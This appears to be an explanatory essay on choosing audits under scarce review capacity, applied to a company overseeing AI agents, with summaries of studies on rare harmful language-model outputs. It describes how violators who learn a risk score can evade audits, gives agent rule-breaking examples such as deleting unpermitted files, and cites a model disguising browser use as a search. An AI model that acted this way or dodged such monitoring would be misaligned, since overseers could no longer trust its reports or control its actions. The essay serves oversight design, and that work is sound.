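# Random and risk-targeted audits when reviewers are scarce

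## What audits are for and three ways to choose them

An audit is a full examination of one selected case to learn whether the party responsible followed the rules. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses the word for its reviews of the books and records behind a tax return. Bank supervisors and arms-control inspectors do comparable work under other names. A company that deploys AI agents (programs, mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision) can also have people review a share of what the agents did.

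Hardly any of these bodies can examine everything, so they have to choose. There are three basic ways to do this: draw cases at random, rank them by a score that predicts trouble, or follow a rule that someone trying to outguess the auditor cannot predict. The best one depends on what the audits are for, and most programmes use the same small number of reviews for several purposes.

### Basic terms and a running example

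A case's selection probability is the chance that the auditor picks it. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are violations. Sensitivity is the chance that an audit of a violating case finds the violation. The chance that a given violation is found is therefore its selection probability times the sensitivity. In practice, sensitivity is below 1. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes how the IRS corrects its audit results for violations that examiners missed. The correction nearly doubles an estimate for individual taxpayers.

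An invented case will make the trade-offs concrete. A company runs AI agents that complete 100,000 tasks a week. In 50 of those tasks the agent breaks a rule, say by deleting files it had no permission to touch, so prevalence is 0.05%, or one task in 2,000. The company does not know the figure of 50. It has enough reviewers to examine 1,000 tasks a week, and for simplicity the reviewers are perfect, with a sensitivity of 1. (If they missed half of the violations in front of them, every count of catches below would halve.)

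Suppose first that the company draws its 1,000 tasks so that every task has a 1% chance of being selected. It then catches 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 violations a week on average, and in about six weeks out of ten it catches none.

The company could instead use a risk score, which ranks tasks by how likely they are to be violations. Suppose the 2,000 highest-ranked tasks contain 25 of the 50 violations. The company picks 1,000 of those tasks at random to review, so each has a one in two chance of being reviewed. It catches 12.5 violations a week on average, 25 times as many as before. The other 25 violations are somewhere in the remaining 98,000 tasks, which nobody reviews, so the reviews give the company no information about that part of its work.

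### Four purposes

If the aim is to catch violations so as to undo the damage or recover the money, targeting usually works much better than random selection. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, compared selection rules using the IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2014, where the true result for each return was already on file. Each rule picked 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. Random picking recovered $12.7 million of under-reported tax over the whole period, while a "greedy" rule, which always takes the returns with the highest predicted adjustment, recovered $43.6 million. The greedy rule also audited fewer honest people, with 36.5% of its audits changing the tax owed by less than $200, compared with 53.1% of the random ones. Second-hand figures from Canada show a similar pattern. *Top ten CRA audit flags*,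 a note by the law firm Gowling WLG, cites a government report in which random audits of smaller businesses found significant non-compliance in 12.2% of cases in 2010–11, and audits chosen by risk assessment found it in 46.7%.

Estimating how many violations there are is a different job, and the ranking of the two methods reverses. In the running example, 1.25% of the tasks that the targeted reviewers examine turn out to be violations. A manager who scaled that rate up to all 100,000 tasks would report 1,250 violations a week, when the truth is 50. A uniform sample has no such bias. It is very noisy, however: each violation caught stands for 100 tasks, so the weekly estimate comes out as 0 or 100 or 200 and never as 50, and only the average over many weeks is right. (How many reviews a usable estimate takes is the next section's subject.)

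Henderson and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem even with a more careful method, which used a statistical model trained on the audited returns to predict the results for all the others. With greedy selection, the estimate of average misreporting was off by 16.4%, against 1.5% for the random sample. The greedy estimate also varied less from one run to the next (a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points against 14.7). This is arguably a drawback in practice, because people are more likely to trust an inaccurate estimate when it is steady.

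Auditors also learn from audits what violations look like. The 25 violations outside the high-scoring group matter most here, because the score misses them. Under targeting, the company never sees one, so it has no examples of them to improve the score with. Under uniform sampling, it sees one about every four weeks. That is slow, but of the two methods only uniform sampling can turn up an unfamiliar kind of violation. The IRS relies on random audits for this reason. Henderson and colleagues explain that its random research audits supply the data for the risk score that steers many of its ordinary audits, and that the results of the ordinary audits do not go back into the score. However, uniform sampling gives the company fewer examples to learn from, about 26 violations a year, while targeting gives it 650, all from the group that the score already ranks high.

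### Why catches are a poor measure of deterrence

The remaining purpose is deterrence. People who might break a rule decide not to because they expect to get caught. Deterrence mainly affects cases that nobody audits, so it is hard to see in an audit office's own figures.

Low revenue from fines can mean that inspections deter people very well or that inspectors are looking in the wrong places, and we can't tell which from the revenue alone. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on trams and buses brought in only about half of their own cost in fines. Avenhaus (2004) pointed out in *Applications of Inspection Games* that a single inspector on the whole network would easily cover his wages with fines, because many passengers would ride without paying. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines.

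*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), a theoretical paper on the auditing of company profits, gives an extreme example of this. Because audits are costly, the best policy in its model audits only those reports where deterrence is worth the expense, and with the lowest probability that removes the gain from a false report. Firms then understate profits only in reports that are never audited, so every audit finds a truthful report and the tax authority collects no penalties. An audit office that judged itself by violations found would call this policy a complete failure, even though no other policy in the model does better. The model assumes that firms know the audit rule and calculate accordingly, which is a strong assumption about real taxpayers.

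Uniform sampling is still not a good deterrent by default. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) explains that a single uniform rate deters only people who would lose enough if caught, and that halving the rate doubles the loss needed to deter someone. At the company's 1% rate, that loss would have to be large.

Targeting instead concentrates the threat. A violation among the 2,000 top-ranked tasks has a 50% chance of detection, and a violation anywhere else has none. This works as long as violators cannot tell which group they are in. Henderson and colleagues left deterrence out of their calculations because they used old tax records, so the taxpayers could not react. But they note that deterrence requires some randomness, because people who know they will escape audit may stop complying. They say this is partly why the IRS has kept the details of its past scoring methods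 secret. If the violators in the running example learned how the score works and moved their violations into the other 98,000 tasks, the number the company catches each week would fall from 12.5 towards zero, and its managers might well mistake the drop for a decline in violations.

### Drawing at random

A uniform random audit gives every case the same probability of selection. It requires a complete list of cases and a fair draw, but no theory about where violations are.

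Random selection need not be uniform, however. For its research audits, the IRS sorts individual returns into 88 strata by features such as income and business activity and sets a separate sampling rate for each, according to *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. For tax year 2017, the chance of selection ranged from 1 in 58,692 in the lowest stratum to 1 in 138 in the highest, and high earners were more likely to be selected. A computer generates 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each return the next number on the list. The IRS audits the return if its number is no larger than its stratum's sampling rate. The estimate is still valid because the IRS knows every selection probability and can weight the audited returns to correct for the unequal rates. An audited return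 from the lowest stratum counts as about 58,692 returns, and one from the highest counts as 138.

Outsiders also need to be able to check that a draw was honest. In July 2022 a news outlet raised suspicions that the IRS had not chosen the people in its 2017 and 2019 research audits at random. A random-number program starts from a seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence. The IRS had set its seeds before the filing season, so a second contractor could rerun the selection, and it got the same returns. TIGTA accepted that the original samples, of more than 10,900 returns for each year, were random. But the IRS had then cut each sample to 4,000 because it lacked staff, and officials had not documented the new seeds before they began. TIGTA found no misconduct, but it could not rule out that somebody had picked a seed that kept particular taxpayers in. As a precaution, anyone who runs random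 audits can easily record the seed before the draw and keep it from the people who might be audited.

### Targeting by risk

In a risk-targeted audit, the auditor chooses a case because it has a high risk score. The IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process* describes the usual arrangement, in which a computer program scores each return for how likely an audit is to change it, based on past experience with similar returns. Staff then screen the highest-scoring returns and choose which ones to audit.

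The benefit of targeting depends on how well the score concentrates violations. The company's score puts half of them in the top 2% of tasks. If the score ranked tasks no better than chance, the top 2,000 would hold one violation on average, and the 1,000 reviews would catch 0.5 a week. So a bad score doesn't reduce catches below what uniform sampling would achieve, as long as violations are unrelated to the ranking. But whether the score is good or bad, targeting means the company sees none of the other 98,000 tasks.

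### Choosing against someone who anticipates the choice

Both of these methods treat violations as fixed, like defects in a batch of steel. An inspection game instead models an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who can gain from a violation and chooses when to commit it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace this branch of game theory to studies of arms control in the 1960s. *Audit Games* (2013) applied similar reasoning to hospitals and banks, extending an older economic theory of crime and punishment to auditors who face a strategic opponent.

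In such a game no fixed choice is stable. If the inspector is certain to inspect, the inspectee complies, and the inspector would rather have saved the effort. But the inspectee violates the rules if no inspection is coming, and then the inspector would rather have inspected. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which the inspector decides at random whether to inspect, using carefully set probabilities.

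A mixed strategy may look just like random sampling from outside, but its probabilities are based on what each side stands to gain and lose. The company's 1% is simply the number of reviews divided by the number of tasks, and takes no account of the violators. For the Munich passengers, Avenhaus calculates a checking rate equal to the fare divided by the fine, so doubling the fine would halve the checks required.

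*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) includes an example in which an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and the inspectee can see whether he has used it. Plain random sampling would choose each period with probability one half. But if the inspector uses the inspection in the first period, the inspectee can violate in the second without risk, so the inspector has a reason to wait. Under von Stengel's formula, he inspects in the first period with probability one third when the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from a successful one, and with probability one fifth when the penalty is three times the gain.

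Mixed strategies and risk targeting both audit some cases more often than others, but they can favor different cases. A risk score is based on where past audits found violations, while the audit probabilities in an inspection game depend on how much a violator would gain. Avenhaus reports from work on arms control that inspectors should put more effort into strata where violators have more to gain. A type of task with no recorded violations might therefore still deserve frequent review, since the reviews could be the reason for the clean record.

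Audits can be unpredictable even if the inspector publishes their probabilities, as long as he hides the individual draws. Avenhaus and colleagues call this announcement "leadership" and treat it as an advantage. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who can commit to his published probabilities gets full compliance for as long as he has inspections left. Keeping the draws hidden can be difficult in practice. One explanation Avenhaus offers for the disappointing fines in Munich is that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before checks began.

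This reasoning about deterrence assumes that the audited party weighs the chance of detection and dislikes the consequences. An audit can deter an AI agent only if getting caught changes what the agent does, or what the people who build and run it do. If it changes nothing, the company in the example will have 50 violations a week whichever tasks it reviews, and it should choose its 1,000 reviews for the violations they catch and for what it can measure and learn from them.

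## How many reviews it takes to bound a rare failure

Suppose the company in the running example reviews 1,000 randomly drawn tasks one week and finds no violations. Its managers want to say that violations are rare. How rare they can claim violations are depends on the number of reviews, how good the reviewers are, and whether all violations matter equally.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a share p of all tasks are violations, a task drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such tasks are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean run is unlikely when p is high. The company can therefore rule out any value of p that would have made its own clean run too great a coincidence. Statisticians usually draw that line at a probability of 5% and speak of 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives the number of clean reviews the company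 needs:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 task in 1,000 is a violation, the company needs 2,995 clean reviews. For 1 in 10,000 it needs 29,956.

When p is small, n is about 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Equivalently, n clean reviews put an upper limit of about 3/n on the violation rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no one in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983. The 3 is for 95% confidence, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

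For the company, 1,000 reviews with no violations give an upper limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In a week of 100,000 tasks, that limit allows about 300 violations, six times the true number. The 300 is a ceiling, but it is easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug regulation, where companies have to use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in their trials, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.

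The company could pool several weeks. Six clean weeks would bring the limit down to 0.05%, or 50 violations a week. But 50 is the true figure, so the chance of six clean weeks in a row is only 5%. The company will more likely find about three violations in its 6,000 reviews, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 7.8 and puts the upper limit at 130 violations a week. A usable estimate takes longer still. Its relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of violations found, so an error of 20% requires 25 violations, which takes the company 50 weeks to find. By then it has probably changed the model that its agents run on, and the earlier reviews may be of little use for estimating the new model's violation rate.

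### Short lists and missed violations

The formula assumes an unlimited number of tasks, but a week's work is finite. If there are N tasks, of which D are violations, the chance that a sample of n misses all the violations is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. This correction only lowers the company's limit from 300 to 298, but it matters more when the sample is a large share of the tasks. If a team completes only 2,000 tasks and reviewers find 1,000 of them clean, the limit is four violations instead of the six given by the rule of three. Setting the chance of missing every violation to 5% and solving for n gives n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D)), which nuclear-safeguards inspectors also use. Both versions require the company to draw tasks individually. It would learn less from reviewing 1,000 tasks from ten long sessions, because tasks in the same session tend to go wrong together.

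The calculations so far assume that reviewers catch every violation in the tasks they review. If they catch only a fraction s, called the sensitivity, a review finds a violation with probability p × s, and the limit becomes 3/(n × s). At a sensitivity of 50%, the number of clean reviews needed for the 1-in-1,000 bound doubles from 2,995 to 5,990, and the upper limit after 1,000 clean reviews rises from 300 violations a week to 600. If reviewers can never recognise some kind of violation, s is zero for that kind, and even reviewing all 100,000 tasks would put no limit on how often it happens.

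An average sensitivity of 50% can hide a kind of violation that reviewers never catch. If reviewers catch half of the violations of every kind, the correction for sensitivity works. But if deleted files and leaked passwords are equally common, reviewers who catch every deletion and no leaks also average 50%. A clean sample would then bound the rate of deletions at 3/n but put no bound on the rate of leaks. The company can measure sensitivity by planting known violations in the reviewers' queue, but only for the kinds that somebody thought to plant. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero.

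### Deciding whether a batch is good enough

Factories faced the same problem long ago, but they wanted a decision about each batch more than an estimate. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) showed how to protect the buyer with as little inspection as possible. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) supplied ready-made plans for the Bell telephone system.

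In this method, called acceptance sampling, a lot is a batch of similar items that a producer submits together for acceptance. The inspector examines a random sample of n items and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than c defects, where c is called the acceptance number. Otherwise, the inspector checks the rest of the lot and corrects every defect.

Such a plan can mistakenly accept a bad lot or reject a good one. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with the worst defect rate the buyer will tolerate. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot of the producer's usual quality.

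Dodge and Romig work through a lot of 1,000 items where the buyer tolerates at most 3% defective, the consumer's risk is 10%, and the producer's usual defect rate is 0.45%. Several plans meet the buyer's requirement. The inspector can examine 75 items and allow no defects, 170 and allow two, or 325 and allow six. With 75 items, he fails 28.7% of ordinary lots and must inspect the rest of each failed lot, so he examines an average of 340 items per lot. With 170 items, he fails only 4.2% and averages 205. Dodge and Romig choose this plan because it requires the least inspection on average.

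An operating characteristic curve plots the chance that a plan accepts a lot against the lot's true defect rate. These are points on the curves for two of the plans:

| True share defective | 170 examined, up to 2 defects allowed | 75 examined, none allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 96% | 71% |
| 1% | 77% | 46% |
| 2% | 31% | 21% |
| 3% | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2% |

An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the 3% limit and then drop to zero, but only full inspection achieves that. Under the plan with 170 items, a lot with 2% defective has only a 31% chance of acceptance, even though it is within the limit. The plan that allows no defects protects the buyer no better at 3% and less well at 5%, and its main effect is to fail more of the good lots. Similarly, a company that launched a full investigation whenever its 1,000 weekly reviews turned up a violation would do so in about four weeks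 out of ten, even with nothing unusual going on.

The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), builds its plans around an acceptance quality limit, which is roughly the worst average defect rate that the buyer finds satisfactory. US farm-produce rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 43*, define a similar limit, set so that lots with exactly that defect rate pass about 95% of the time. ISO also has switching rules, which tighten inspection when quality deteriorates and allow smaller samples or skip some randomly chosen lots when a producer has a consistently good record. Part of ISO's stated purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer, so the inspections are partly a deterrent.

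Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objected to fixing the two risks at conventional values and argued that they should depend on the lot size and other features of the problem. This seems right for AI agents too, since a 10% chance of accepting a bad week is more serious when the failures are deleted databases than when they are spelling mistakes.

ISO also recommends its standard for maintenance records and administrative procedures, so a week of agent tasks could in principle serve as a lot. But the standard is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and a new model version arguably starts a new process. (A companion standard for isolated lots, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), omits the switching rules.) Dodge and Romig also assume that the inspector can examine the whole lot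 if the sample fails. The company has reviewers for only 1,000 of the 100,000 tasks, so it would need some other response to a bad week, such as pausing the agents or undoing their changes.

### When one violation matters more than the rest

All these plans count defects and treat them alike. Under the plan that allows two defects in 170 items, a single catastrophic item can never cause a lot to be rejected by itself, even if the inspector finds it. The plan that allows no defects would miss the item 92.5% of the time. Dodge and Romig warn that sampling may not suit characteristics that are vital to how a product works, and ISO has special provisions for critical defects.

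A random sample can badly misestimate losses when one rare violation causes most of them. Suppose 49 of the company's 50 weekly violations cost $1,000 each to repair, and the other destroys a customer database at a cost of $1 million. The true weekly loss is $1,049,000. In 99 weeks out of 100, the random sample misses the catastrophic violation, and the company's estimate of its losses averages $49,000. In the other week, the estimate is about $100 million. Enlarging the sample helps very slowly. A 95% chance of catching the one catastrophic task requires 95,000 reviews, by the finite-list formula with D = 1.

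The company can do better by stratifying its tasks, as the IRS does with tax returns in its research audits. Perhaps only 1,000 of the week's tasks give an agent permission to delete customer data. If reviewers examine 600 of those, they have a 60% chance of catching the catastrophic one, up from 1%. That leaves 400 reviews for the other 99,000 tasks, where a clean result could now leave about 740 violations undetected. The trade is good if catastrophes are confined to the first group. Permissions are fairly solid evidence that they are, as long as agents cannot get around them, and stronger evidence than a score that only predicts trouble.

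### Making rare failures easier to find

Another remedy is to test the agents in conditions where failure is more likely. On its own, such a stress test finds failures but doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary work. To estimate that rate, the tester has to know how much more often each case comes up in the test than in ordinary work. If a case comes up 100 times as often in the test, a failure on it counts as one hundredth of a failure. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

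Targeted sampling helps most when failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that in maths problems generated from templates, a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate number of a model's errors. Its method repeatedly shifts sampling towards such inputs. The aim is to distinguish a model that is right 99.9% of the time (1,000 errors in a million queries) from one that is right 99.999% of the time (10 errors in a million).

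In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to the same request. They first asked each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once in its most predictable setting, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it misbehaved more readily, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force.

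To get these savings, the tester needs the model's weights and an automated judge that recognises harm. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the question. In one case, an innocent-looking rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to about one in five.

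In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the rate of rare events in stages, without using the model's weights. One test measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a runaway response of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). They sent it 1,000 artificial prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses ran past 878 tokens. They then generated variations on the prompts behind that tenth, keeping only those whose responses also passed 878 tokens, and the longest tenth of this new set ran past 1,719. Repeating the step raised the cutoff to 8,118, and in the final set 335 of 1,000 responses passed 20,000. Multiplying the fractions from each stage gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two such responses.

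The method requires a behaviour that comes in degrees, like length. Many violations do not. If an agent has not deleted a file, for example, there is no way to tell how close it came. The prompts were also far from ordinary use, because a mathematical rule built them from tokens in another model's vocabulary. Changing that other model moved some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Their averages agreed with direct sampling in the four set-ups where they compared the two, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

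### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester can also try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce a given harmful output, even if the model normally refused, instead of recording a yes-or-no result. They took the ten queries with the highest probabilities and plotted −ln(−ln(probability)) for each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries with a probability at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that these points often fall near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

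Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When the queries sought instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances, the straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. The average error of the straight-line forecast was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that, although the absolute differences were small.

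The method appeals to auditors because it uses information from near misses, which is lost when they record only that a sample had no failures. But the line is fitted to ten points and is not guaranteed to continue beyond them. Most of the misuse tests measured the chance of the model producing one fixed sentence, or a keyword in it, because checking every possible harmful answer takes a lot of resources. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source. The method assumes no "distribution shift", in their words, but real users may change what they ask once a model is released. An agent facing new kinds of task would also break this assumption.

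### Testing on realistic work

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a very large sample of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of what the graders later found in real use.

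Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none in a sample of about 700,000 items from real use of GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, this would put the limit for any one kind at about 1 in 230,000. They claimed a looser limit of about 1 in 35,000 because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they wanted 95% confidence for up to ten new kinds at once. Meeting both conditions takes about 20 expected occurrences instead of three. This is a sensible way to account for the search's limited sensitivity, though it still assumes that the search never misses anything that occurs ten times.

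A larger sample can do little to improve a forecast when the test differs from real use. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

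Even a sample of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the oversampling, as in the methods above. They add that this would not be enough if a new model can do things that the old conversations give it no occasion to do.

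## Choosing an audit rate that deters

Suppose outside contractors set up the company's agents, and a contractor can gain by letting an agent break a rule, perhaps by skipping a slow permission check. The contractor weighs that gain against the risk of getting caught, so the company can work out how often it must audit to make violations not worth the risk.

### The deterrence threshold

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), which treats the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as two things a government can choose. In this theory, a potential offender compares what he gains if he gets away with the offense to what he loses if he doesn't. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax evasion in 1972.

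Say that a contractor gains 10 from a violation that nobody catches and loses 90 from one that a reviewer catches. If the company inspects a share q of the tasks and its reviewers never miss anything, the contractor can expect to gain 10 × (1 − q) and lose 90 × q. The violation stops paying when the expected penalty, 90q, exceeds the expected gain. The two are equal at

q = 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%

This is the deterrence threshold, which in general equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If reviewers catch only a fraction s of the violations they inspect (their sensitivity), the company has to divide the threshold by s, so a sensitivity of 50% raises it from 10% to 20%. With a sensitivity below 10%, even inspecting every task would not deter this contractor.

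A larger penalty can make up for a lower rate. If the contractor stood to lose 190, the threshold would fall to 5%. The company's actual rate of 1% would deter him only if he stood to lose 990, or 99 times what he gains.

### Why violations can persist whatever the penalty

The threshold rate would deter violations, but the company also has to want to inspect at that rate. Suppose each inspection costs the company 1, and catching a violation saves it 50 in damage. Suppose also that the contractor always has something to gain from a violation on this kind of task, and that each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the contractor's payoff and the second is the company's.

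| | Contractor complies | Contractor violates |
|---|---|---|
| Company inspects | 0, −1 | −90, −1 |
| Company does not inspect | 0, 0 | 10, −50 |

No cell is stable, so each side plays a mixed strategy, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by switching. The contractor is indifferent between complying and violating when the company inspects 10% of the time. The company loses 1 if it inspects, whatever the contractor does, and an average of 50 × p if it doesn't, where p is the chance of a violation. These losses are equal when p = 1/50, or 2%. The company would do best to inspect every task if violations were more frequent than that, and none if they were less frequent.

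Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If the company raises the contractor's loss from 90 to 190, the inspection rate falls from 10% to 5%, but violations stay at 2% because neither number in 1/50 has changed. The harsher penalty only saves the company some inspections. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) credits George Tsebelis with drawing attention to this paradox of penalties in criminal justice. To reduce violations in this game, the company has to make inspections cheaper or gain more from each violation it catches. If an inspection cost 0.5, for example, violations would fall to 1%.

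The paradox depends on the company getting nothing out of the penalty. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine gives him more reason to inspect. With a gain of 10, a fine of 90 and an inspection cost of 1, their formula gives a violation rate of 1/(10 + 90), or 1%. Raising the fine to 190 halves it. (An inspector who lives off fines may also be tempted to accuse innocent people, which this game leaves out.)

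### Announcing a rate and keeping to it

The company can do much better through leadership, which means announcing its audit rate and being believed, as the first section described. Michael Maschler introduced the idea for arms control in 1966. In von Stengel's version, the inspector uses something like a roulette wheel to decide when to inspect, with a probability that the other side can verify. If the company announces a rate just above 10%, every contractor does better by complying.

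Without the announcement, the company makes 10,000 inspections per 100,000 tasks of this kind, at a cost of 10,000. It misses 1,800 of the 2,000 violations, which costs it another 90,000. With the announcement, it makes about the same number of inspections and there are no violations, so its total cost falls from 100,000 to about 10,000.

Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. If the contractor's loss rises to 190, the company can announce a rate just above 5%, halve its inspections, and still have no violations. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version of this for people who claim benefits or credit. An auditor who can commit is never worse off with higher penalties, because he can reduce his audit rate in proportion without changing anyone's incentives.

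The announced rate needs to be above the 10% threshold, since at exactly 10% the contractor has no reason to prefer complying. In an example from Das and colleagues, claimants are entitled to either 1 or 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, which puts the threshold at 25%. With a rate just above 25%, everyone is honest and the payer's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, claimants do equally well by lying, so they could all lie and leave the payer with 0.25. The company should leave a margin because it will not know its contractors' gains and losses exactly. Inspecting 12% of the 100,000 tasks instead of 10% adds only 2,000 inspections.

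The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that in practice the vast majority of inspected parties behave legally. Announced audit rates could explain this better than the game with unannounced rates, which predicts a small but steady number of violations. However, some of the inspected parties would presumably have complied anyway.

However, once everyone complies, each inspection costs the company 1 and finds nothing. The company could save money by quietly skipping some. If the contractors expect this, they won't believe the announcement, and violations return to 2%. Von Stengel notes that the inspector needs the power to commit because he would otherwise respond to compliance by not inspecting. In an ordinary organisation, the temptation is likely to arise when budgets are set, since a review team that has found nothing for a year is easy to cut.

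The company can make it harder for itself to stop auditing. It could pay an outside firm in advance for a fixed number of inspections, publish how many it has completed, or record the seed for its random draw, as the IRS did, so that contractors can check the draw afterwards. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* suggests that commitment is a reasonable assumption where audit rules are public or fixed by law, as with compulsory supervision of exams.

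### Few inspections over many periods

When an inspector has only a few visits to make over a long time, each visit he uses weakens the threat that remains. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied this problem in 1962, with arms-control treaties in mind. In his game, the inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, and the other side sees each inspection as it happens.

The first section gave the solution for one inspection over two periods. To derive it and extend it to longer games, start with the last period and work backwards. Suppose that the inspectee plans a single violation, which gains him 1 if it succeeds and costs him 1 if it fails. Let v(n, m) be what he expects to gain when n periods and m inspections remain. If the inspector has no inspections left, v is 1, because the inspectee can violate safely. If he has enough for every remaining period, v is 0. In between,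 the inspector inspects now with probability p, and the inspectee has two options:

- If he violates now, he expects (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1, or 1 − 2p.
- If he waits, he expects p × v(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × v(n − 1, m).

The inspector chooses the p that makes these equal. With two periods and one inspection, waiting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Setting this equal to 1 − 2p gives p = 1/3, so v(2, 1) is also 1/3. With three periods, waiting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/3. Setting this equal to 1 − 2p gives p = 1/4, so v(3, 1) is 1/2. The inspector therefore inspects in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and in the last with the remaining probability of 1/2.

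Von Stengel shows that, in general, an inspector with one inspection should be equally likely to use it in each period except the last, and 1 + b times as likely to use it in the last, where b is the penalty divided by the gain. For the contractor who gains 10 or loses 90, b is 9. If the company has one inspection for a five-day week, it should inspect with probability 1/14 on each of the first four days and 10/14 on Friday.

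The schedule puts so much weight on Friday because an inspection deters the contractor only until it is used. If the company announces this schedule, he complies until he has seen the inspection and then violates if any days are left, which happens in 4 weeks out of 14, or 29%. If every day were equally likely, he would have days left after the inspection in 80% of weeks.

This difficulty arises only because the contractor can see the inspection. If the company hid it from him until the week was over, he would face a one-in-five chance of inspection each day, which is twice his threshold, and no day would be safe for a violation. A company that reviews its agents' logs could easily hide its inspections, since nobody else needs to know which logs a reviewer has opened.

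An inspector usually doesn't know whether he has already missed a violation, or how many more the inspectee is planning. In von Stengel's model, he doesn't need to know either, as long as the first detected violation ends the game and the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. His best inspection probabilities then depend only on how many periods and inspections remain. With any other pattern of penalties, those probabilities would also depend on the violations the inspectee still plans.

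The advice to save inspections does not apply to every kind of offender. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes someone with truckloads of toxic waste who can pay to dispose of each load legally or dump it in the river. In one example, he has 20 loads and 20 days, the inspector has one inspection, and legal disposal costs half as much as getting caught. The inspector should use the inspection on the first day with probability one half. Because the polluter has a load to get rid of every day and carries on after getting caught, today's choice does not affect tomorrow's, and each day has its own threshold for deterrence. Saving inspections makes more sense against someone who is waiting for a single opportunity.

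### When the budget cannot reach the threshold

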